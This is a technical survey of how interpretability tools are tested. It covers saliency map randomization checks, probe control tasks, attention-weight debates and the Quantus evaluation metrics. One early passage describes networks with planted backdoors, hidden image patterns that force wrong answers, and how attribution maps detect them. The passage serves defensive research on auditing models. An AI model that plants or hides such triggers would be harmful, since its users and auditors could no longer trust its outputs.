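Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, measured how much healthy networks differ from each other. They trained 12 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, identical except for the random numbers used in training, and compared them with 24 abnormal versions. For each image, they divided the average distance between the suspect network's map $z$ and the healthy maps $z_1,\dots,z_n$ by the average distance among the healthy maps:

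$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ approximates how different two pictures look to people. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than every healthy network's.

Ten of the networks had stark abnormalities, such as training on very noisy images, which in most cases also lowered their accuracy. The other 14 had subtler ones. Six contained backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network answer wrongly whenever they appear in an image. Four were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, three on data missing one of the classes, and one on photographs with blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt tested four attribution methods, as well as caricatures, which are generated images that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to.

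| Method | Stark abnormalities detected (of 10) | Subtle abnormalities detected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 |

No method detected the missing classes or the blurred faces. Guided backpropagation detected more subtle abnormalities than Grad-CAM, the reverse of their results on the 2018 tests.

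Using only ordinary photographs, integrated gradients detected just one of the six backdoored networks. Denain and Steinhardt then mixed in photographs that contained the hidden pattern. For every backdoor, integrated gradients scored an image with the pattern higher than an ordinary one at least 94 percent of the time. As in the 2022 result on hospital tags, the maps were much more useful to someone who already had an image that triggers the fault.

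### Are planted faults too simple?

Watermarks and white boxes are simpler than most of what a network might wrongly learn from real data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from experiments that plant them might not transfer to real-world settings, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

Yang and Kim conceded that a method that does well on BAM may still be wrong about real photographs, but they argued that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this when their results got worse on natural backgrounds. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose. Their healthy networks were unusually alike, and half of their backdoors affected 30 to 50 percent of the training images, far more than a careful attacker would need.

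This is a good defence of the negative results, but it does not support the positive ones, such as the high scores for the bamboo background. It also depends on artificial tests differing from real ones only in being easier, when they can be unrepresentative in other ways, as the black backgrounds and the dispute over the dogs show. Yona and Greenfeld had criticised the tasks in the 2018 experiments on similar grounds.

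### Links to the 2018 tests

Two of these studies build directly on the 2018 paper and share authors with it. Yang and Kim introduce BAM by citing the finding that some maps look identical after randomization. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes the randomization tests in its categories of bugs, and the team used them to narrow down the methods for its user study.

The 2018 tests influenced the 2022 papers less directly. Denain and Steinhardt cite them in their introduction as evidence that many methods fail basic checks. However, they take their goal of finding model errors from the 2020 debugging paper. Adebayo and colleagues also build mainly on that paper and discuss the 2018 results in an appendix.

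Zhou and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the 2018 tests, and Kim and colleagues call theirs "orthogonal". Both groups were responding mainly to the lack of maps known to be correct. Earlier researchers had worked around this by planting known answers. Yang and Kim name a controlled experiment in the 2018 paper on TCAV as their closest predecessor, and Shrikumar and colleagues had done much the same with synthetic DNA in 2016.

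## Random controls for probes, attention and text explanations, 2018 to 2023

Language model researchers began using random controls at about the same time as Adebayo and colleagues, mostly without reference to saliency maps. They wanted to check the results of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test whether these encode some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe's accuracy in labeling the words of new sentences does not by itself show that the network has learned some grammar.

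But the probe may have learned the grammar from its own training data. Suppose the activations for "dog" reveal only that the word is "dog". A probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences can still learn that "dog" is usually a noun, and it will score well on new sentences that contain the word.

### Probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, after training them on tasks such as translation or predicting the next word. They froze the trained networks and trained probes on their activations. One set of probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. Another predicted "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe a word's role in the sentence's structure. As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman also probed LSTMs with random weights.

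The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent. The last row is a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

| | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

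With all the data, the best trained network scored 97 percent on parts of speech, and the untrained network came within about 3 points of it. Reporting only the 97 percent would have made training seem to contribute far more than it did. With 1 percent of the data, the gap grew to 20 points.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes a lot of data. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network, so the untrained networks' activations preserve the surrounding words especially well. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from preserving those words better.

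The paper appeared in September 2018, before the full version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and does not cite the workshop version. Zhang and Bowman mention earlier work that used random LSTMs as a baseline, and reservoir computing, an older technique that trains only a classifier on top of a fixed random network. Both groups had noticed how much a network's architecture can do before any training, and they seem to have arrived at random controls independently.

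### Random tags for real words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomized the labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. For example, "run" might always get tag 12, whether it was a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, but a probe can solve it by memorizing each word's tag, since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

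They defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its accuracy on the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

The table shows part-of-speech results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model whose activations many researchers used at the time. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes from becoming too powerful.

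| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but much better at learning arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind was slightly more accurate on arbitrary answers (93.0 percent) than on real ones (92.3 percent).

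Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when accuracy does not. With a hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer and an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.0 and 97.1 percent, but the second layer's selectivity was 8.8, compared with 1.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the second layer makes it harder to tell which word is which, so the probe must get its accuracy from something the network learned.

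That argument is plausible, but it conflicts with their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. A probe has to recover the word from the activations before it can look up the arbitrary tag, so its control accuracy also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe. Its control accuracy was 74.48 percent, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite.

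*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for a control but objected that the random task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. The paper proposed control functions, which keep the real labels and replace the activations with less informative ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replied that the criteria based on control tasks and control functions have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, which also accounts for the probe's confidence. The choice of measure seems to matter more, since the paper found a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.13 between selectivity computed with accuracy and selectivity computed with cross-entropy.

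Hewitt and Liang do not cite Adebayo and colleagues, but both papers cite the 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang, Moritz Hardt and others on networks that memorize random labels. Adebayo and colleagues, who include Hardt, write that these experiments inspired their label randomization test. Hewitt and Liang explain that, unlike Zhang and colleagues, they randomize labels by word rather than by example, so that there is a pattern to learn.

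Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for reading models' internals, presents selectivity as the way to check a probe. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, calls its controls "direct descendants" of Hewitt and Liang's.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea well. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model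 and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Shuffled and frozen attention

Attention weights looked like a ready-made explanation for text classifiers. In the models under discussion, an LSTM produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for every word, and the prediction is based on their average, weighted by attention $\alpha_t$:

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

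In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the highly weighted words were responsible for the prediction, shuffling should have changed it, but often it barely did. In one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

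They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" but gave nearly the same prediction. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the cause, since each $h_t$ can contain information from the whole text. A weight on "waste" therefore applies to a state that can also contain information about other words. The correlations between attention and the gradient fit this explanation. On the classification datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.08 to 0.47 for LSTMs, but 0.65 to 0.81 for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

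Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the parameters that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any real model. They also thought the search for alternative weights had too much freedom, because a typical film review has 179 words and many combinations of 179 weights can produce the same single-number output.

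To compare models with and without learned attention fairly, Wiegreffe and Pinter's "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) trained new LSTMs whose attention was frozen at equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped these datasets.

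Then they used the LSTM's attention weights as fixed weights in a simple model that sees each word without its context. For comparison, they trained complete LSTMs to make the same predictions as the original but with attention as different from the original's as possible, and used their attention weights in the simple model. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
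|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

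The original LSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, and the adversarial weights usually hurt it. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it is less clear that they explain the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights encode a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent", whereas a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model. They also confirmed Jain and Wallace's suspicion that, for some tasks, adversarial LSTMs can predict equally well with very different attention.

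Neither paper cites Adebayo and colleagues, and the debate developed separately. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Jain and Wallace's critique led other researchers to modify attention to make it easier to interpret, and led Bastings and Filippova to ask why attention is needed as an explanation when saliency methods exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments rather than theory.

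### From images to text

Saliency methods also work on text, where they score each word. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) followed up on Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper and asked whether its verdicts apply to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and their colleagues were members of the Facebook team that had released a library of attribution methods a year earlier, described in *Captum* (2020).

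They applied cascading randomization to an Inception image classifier and to BERT, a transformer language model trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tested integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. For images, the maps made with the multiplication stayed visibly similar to the original as more layers were randomized. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and the SSIM score was about half as high. For text, the median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero for both versions.

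The difference comes partly from how the method scores words. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients scores each number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores up to get one score per word, so positive and negative values largely cancelled out. The numbers also don't form a visible shape, as the pixels in an image of a bird do.

They concluded that randomization changes text explanations more than image explanations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Signed rank correlation, which they calculated for both, fell to around zero in each case. They also checked only about ten examples of each kind. Still, the study gives good reason to run a new test on text before applying a verdict on image maps to it, and its advice to compare explanations with and without the multiplication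 is easy to follow.

### Explanations that cite training examples

Some methods explain a prediction by showing similar examples from the training data, such as training images of cats when the model has classified an image as a cat. Which examples they show depends on how they measure similarity. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied the parameter randomization test from Adebayo and colleagues to 14 similarity measures, on two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

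The check ranked all the training examples by their similarity to each test example, once with the trained model and once with a random one. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero. Seven similarity measures failed. Three of them compare the raw inputs and never use the model, so their correlation is always 1. The other four compare activations, and their correlation was above 0.7 on some datasets. Three of these use the activations of all layers, and may fail because similar images already have similar activations in an untrained network, as the 2018 results on architecture would suggest.

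Hanawa and colleagues then tested whether the most similar training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. This separated the measures that had passed:

| Measure | Randomization test | Same class |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 99.6% |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer activations | passed | 88.8% |
| Cosine similarity of activations in all layers | failed | 87.1% |
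| Influence function | passed | 37.2% |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 22.6% |

The influence function estimates how much the model's error on a test example would grow if a training example were removed. Like the Fisher kernel, it repeatedly ranked a few training examples with unusually large gradients highest, regardless of the test example. Both measures pass the randomization test because their rankings depend on the model, but those examples make poor explanations.

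Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all their tests. They note that the class test measures plausibility. A model that relies on backgrounds might treat a cat on a sofa as similar to a dog on a sofa, and a faithful explanation would then show the dog.

The label randomization test does not seem to have spread in the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found that the test had been reported only for methods that score parts of the input, although it could be extended to other methods.

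### Pictures of what a unit detects

Researchers use feature visualizations, artificial images that strongly activate one unit of a network, to find out what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) cite the checks on saliency maps as a model for their own test, although theirs doesn't use random weights. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the saliency map checks.

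They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. For every layer of Inception-V1, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations produced by the visualization and by photographs of the same class. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

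In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that low scores in the earliest layers could arise because an artificial image may legitimately differ from photographs in colour and texture, but they find this explanation less convincing for the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They recommend the check for new visualization methods and warn that passing it would not prove a method reliable.

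### Controls with nothing to find

These experiments all test a tool on a case where there is nothing relevant to find and check whether its score falls. The untrained LSTMs had learned no grammar, the arbitrary tags followed no grammatical rules, and equal attention weights single out no word. Researchers later used random baselines in the same way to test sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler parts.

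A low score on such a control is informative only if the tool could have scored high. Hewitt and Liang's probes could have done so by memorizing, because each word kept its arbitrary tag in the test sentences. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how language models represent emotions, instead shuffled the labels of individual training examples and tested the probe on new examples with their real labels. The probe's accuracy fell from 63.6 to 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The probe could hardly have done better however much it memorized, because nothing it learned from the shuffled labels applied to the new examples. A classifier that used only the words in the text, without the model's activations, reached 54.6 percent, so the original probe's lead over it was 9 points, compared with 53 over the shuffled control.

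## Randomization checks in evaluation toolkits, and their correction

From 2022, researchers could run a randomization check with a few lines of code. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) presented *Quantus*, an open-source Python library of metrics for evaluating explanations, mainly saliency maps. They complained that researchers kept inventing their own tests and running them with different settings, which made results hard to compare and sometimes contradictory.

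### From a pass to a score

Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups. The last column of the table shows how many metrics each group had when the paper came out in a journal in 2023.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the highlighted parts of the input changes the output | 9 |
| Localization | Whether the map highlights the labelled object | 6 |
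| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the input changes slightly | 4 |
| Complexity | Whether the map highlights only a few parts | 3 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the map satisfies properties such as completeness | 3 |
| Randomization | Whether the map changes when the model or the labels are randomized | 2 |

The library also includes several older tests, among them the pixel-removal test of Samek and colleagues and the pointing game. Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, a catalogue page that reproduces the library's documentation, gives the total as more than 35 metrics. According to the documentation, the original authors have not verified these implementations, and a metric may not measure what its name suggests.

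The parameter randomization metric first computes the map $e$ of an image for the trained network. It then randomizes the weights of a layer $l$, computes the map $\hat{e}_l$ for the same image and class, and measures the similarity $\rho$ of the two maps:

$$q_l=\rho(e,\hat{e}_l)$$

The user can randomize the layers cumulatively, as in cascading randomization, or one at a time. Averaging the similarities over layers and images gives a single score for the attribution method.

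Averaging similarity over the steps of a cascade can hide a method's insensitivity to the upper layers, which is the main reason for rejecting guided backpropagation. Suppose the similarity after four steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for one method, and 0.5 at every step for another. Both average 0.5, but the first method's maps barely change when the upper layers are randomized.

Turning the check into a score also changed how researchers interpreted it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues required only that a method's maps differ substantially after randomization. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues attribute to them the stronger claim that a method is more faithful the faster the similarity falls. They also write that the 2018 paper recommends gradient-based methods, although it recommends no method. A score without a threshold encourages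 this stronger interpretation, because users can do little with it except compare it with other scores.

### Changing the class instead of the weights

The second randomization metric in Quantus, Random Logit, leaves the trained network as it is. It comes from *When Explanations Lie*, and its name refers to logits, the raw class scores. The metric compares the map for a class $y$ with the map for another class $y'$, chosen at random:

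$$q=\rho\big(E(x,f,y),\,E(x,f,y')\big),\qquad y'\neq y$$

If the two maps are very similar, the method's output depends little on which class the user chooses. Sixt and colleagues had found this with LRP's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Random Logit needs only two maps per image, and both describe a network that someone might use. But its result depends on the class chosen at random for the second map. A network may recognise two breeds of cat by the same ears and fur, so two faithful maps could look alike, while the maps for a cat and a fire engine should differ more. If there are only two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so the maps may highlight the same pixels with opposite signs. Like the parameter test, Random Logit would also give a good score to a method that draws new random dots each time.

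### Other toolkits

Xplique, another open-source toolkit, offers both metrics with different settings. By default, it randomizes only the top quarter of the layers, starting from the output, according to its documentation page *Model Randomization Metric*. It then reports the average rank correlation between the old and new maps. This default is good for catching methods that ignore the upper layers, but the score is not comparable with an average over a full cascade in Quantus, even though both toolkits carry out the same basic check.

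Xplique uses SSIM instead of rank correlation for the class comparison. Its *Random Logit Metric* page introduces the metric with a quotation about saliency methods that do not depend on the training data or the model's parameters, although the metric changes neither.

Hedström and colleagues compared Quantus with three other libraries, none of which had a randomization metric. One of them, Captum, had two evaluation metrics, one for faithfulness and one for robustness. Its developers knew about the randomization test, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues had run it on images and text in 2021. Captum users can still run the test through Quantus, which has built-in support for Captum's methods and can rerun them after randomizing the network.

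### Why noisy maps score well

Binder and colleagues found that ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change under randomization gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by a removal test. They used three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 photographs. In the first experiment, they randomized each network from the output layer down and measured SSIM. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored better than guided backpropagation and LRP because their maps changed more.

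In the second experiment, they altered the photographs instead of the networks. They took the 30 highest-scoring regions in each map and replaced them, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less unnatural than it would with patches of random noise. The class probability fell much further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the three gradient-based methods, which suggests that the regions they scored highest mattered more to the classification. Most of the team had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in this result.

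Their first explanation concerns noise. Suppose two maps share a picture with variance $S$, and each also contains its own unrelated noise with variance $N$. Apart from a small constant, the part of SSIM that compares patterns rather than brightness is then

$$\frac{S}{S+N}$$

Without noise, this equals 1. If the noise has four times the variance of the picture, it drops to 0.2, even though the picture has not changed. A method can therefore improve its randomization score by adding noise.

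Binder and colleagues prove a more general version for maps whose patches have fixed average brightness and do not correlate negatively. In that case, the lowest expected SSIM comes from maps that are statistically unrelated, and it is at most

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the two maps and $c_2$ is the small constant in SSIM. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009, so two noise maps with a standard deviation of 0.1 would score at most 0.043. That is an almost perfect result for maps that contain no information.

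Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives the plain gradient and gradient times input an advantage on randomization checks. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad benefit less because they average many gradients. The published paper adds that researchers who use the randomization score to tune a method may end up with a noisier version.

### Why faithful maps may stay similar

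The second explanation is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. The network has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever the weights in $g$ are, so a faithful map should give the pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomization.

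Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, randomizing everything above its twelfth layer. In a photograph of a man holding a fish, LRP still highlighted the outline of the fish and the man's face and hat, and still marked the lake behind them as unimportant. The lake was already unimportant in a map of the lower layers alone.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and every strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one. When the strong inputs make a positive contribution, there is at most about a 3 percent chance that the weak ones together contribute more. With a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones, that limit rises to 25 percent.

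Many newer networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because most of the signal had bypassed the randomized layer.

These arguments show that the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods, but they are less convincing as a defence of guided backpropagation. A method that partly redraws the image may do well in the blurring test just because it highlights edges and texture, which blurring destroys, and because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. The test cannot show whether the map would be the same for another class, which was the serious objection to guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues admit that their removal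 test is also imperfect, because it produces unnatural images and depends on how the experimenter alters them.

They also accept the 2018 paper's basic principle that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation. They think the similarity score should serve only as a "binary test" of whether randomization has any effect.

Binder and colleagues softened their criticism of the randomization test between versions. In the 2022 preprint, they call it "often overestimated" and state as a fact that people treat it as the only criterion for choosing methods. In the abstract published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, they write that the test "can be overinterpreted if regarded as a primary criterion". In the preprint's conclusion they argue against using the test to rank methods, while in the published one they caution against relying on any single method of evaluation.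 Neither version includes a count of papers to support the preprint's "often", so the word is best read as the impression of experienced researchers.

### Images with more than one object

Yona and Greenfeld had questioned the test for another reason. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit. An untrained network may also respond to it, because the rest of the image produces no signal. The two networks' saliency maps could then look alike even if the attribution method is faithful. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem.

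In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore defined the effect of training on a map as an average over several possible tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big)\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 experiments correspond to this formula restricted to ordinary tasks.

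They then designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both to 99 percent accuracy. In another experiment, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy.

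In the examples shown, guided backpropagation passes as well as the plain gradient does. Its map highlights the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both pictures for a random ResNet-18 and an ordinary pretrained one. On the digits, it highlights whichever object the network learned to use.

This is good evidence against the original claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't rule out that the method ignores the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones and did not randomize the upper layers separately. A network trained to ignore the baboon may suppress it in layers that guided backpropagation does respond to. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, and the method did worse on Yang and Kim's photographs.

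Yona and Greenfeld also agree that nobody should debug a model with explanations that do not depend on it. They worry that, with suitable tasks, this requirement is so easy to meet that it no longer separates good methods from bad ones. They suggest comparing methods on artificial tasks that resemble the intended use, much as the experiments with planted faults do.

### Two revised versions of the test

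The makers of Quantus responded to these problems by revising the metric. Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented two new versions in *Sanity Checks Revisited* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the fuller *Fresh Look* paper followed in 2024. Weber and Lapuschkin, who worked on Quantus, also worked on both the criticism by Binder and colleagues and the revision.

Smooth MPRT reduces the noise by applying SmoothGrad to every method before comparing the maps. It averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image, separately for the trained and the randomized network, where $\eta_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$:

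$$q_{\mathrm{smooth}}=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+\eta_i;f),\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+\eta_i;\hat{f}_l)\Big)$$

Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, because the results changed little beyond that number.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging made the maps of gradient-based methods much more similar before and after randomization, which worsened their scores. Guided backpropagation and one version of LRP were barely affected. This supports the argument that noise had improved the scores of gradient-based methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise removed by averaging 50 copies therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

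Efficient MPRT no longer compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when every layer is random:

$$q_{\mathrm{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

To calculate the complexity $\xi$, the metric sorts the map's scores into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Suppose there are four bins, and the trained network's map has 70 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in each of the others, which gives a complexity of 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly, the complexity rises by 47 percent to 1.39, and the metric gives 0.47. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly too.

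This version needs only two maps per image and avoids SSIM's bias toward noise. A method that produces random dots should score around zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomization.

However, the calculation ignores where in the image the scores are. If a map highlighted the left half of the image before randomization and the right half afterwards, its complexity would stay the same and the metric would be zero, although the map had changed completely. The metric also randomizes all the layers, so, like Arun and colleagues' chest X-ray study, it cannot detect a method that ignores only the upper layers.

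This may help to explain why guided backpropagation, which did badly in 2018, ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with the new metric. The rankings of the ten methods tested differed strongly between the old and new metrics, and no method was best in all four combinations of network and dataset. Random maps usually ranked lower than they had under the original test, which is an improvement. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below random maps.

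### Testing the metrics themselves

Several versions of the same test give different rankings, so researchers need a way to choose between them. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a tool for this called MetaQuantus. It checks whether a metric behaves consistently rather than whether it gives the right answer, since nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph.

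The tool alters either the image or the network's weights, first slightly and then severely. A slight change leaves the predicted class the same, for example multiplying each weight by a random number very close to 1. A severe change alters the prediction. A good metric should meet four conditions:

- After a slight change, its scores stay about the same.
- After a slight change, it ranks the attribution methods in the same order.
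- After a severe change, its scores are clearly different.
- After a severe change, its scores are worse than before.

MetaQuantus scores each of the four conditions between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. A perfect average is hard to reach because the tool uses the p-value of a statistical test for the first condition. If a slight change has no systematic effect, p-values typically spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The original parameter randomization test scored 0.45 and 0.47 on this condition, so it probably did about as well as it could.

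On ImageNet, the parameter randomization test scored 0.697 overall, just below pixel flipping, which was the best of the ten metrics at 0.698. Random Logit scored 0.604. Across all the datasets, the randomization and robustness groups did best. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this may be because the metrics in these groups already involve some randomness.

They emphasise that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. Binder and colleagues' criticism shows why this matters, because a metric that consistently favours noisy maps could still score highly on MetaQuantus.

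The revised metrics were somewhat more reliable than the original. In the 2024 paper, Hedström and colleagues ran MetaQuantus on all three metrics with four sets of attribution methods. The table shows the average over the four sets.

| Network and data | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.572 | 0.592 | 0.675 |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | 0.628 | 0.637 | 0.661 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.640 |
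| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.610 |

At least one of the two new versions beat the original in each of the 16 comparisons, but each version on its own won 12. Efficient MPRT was clearly better than the original on the handwritten digits but slightly worse on ResNet-18. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Hedström and colleagues developed both the new metrics and the tool used to rate them, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

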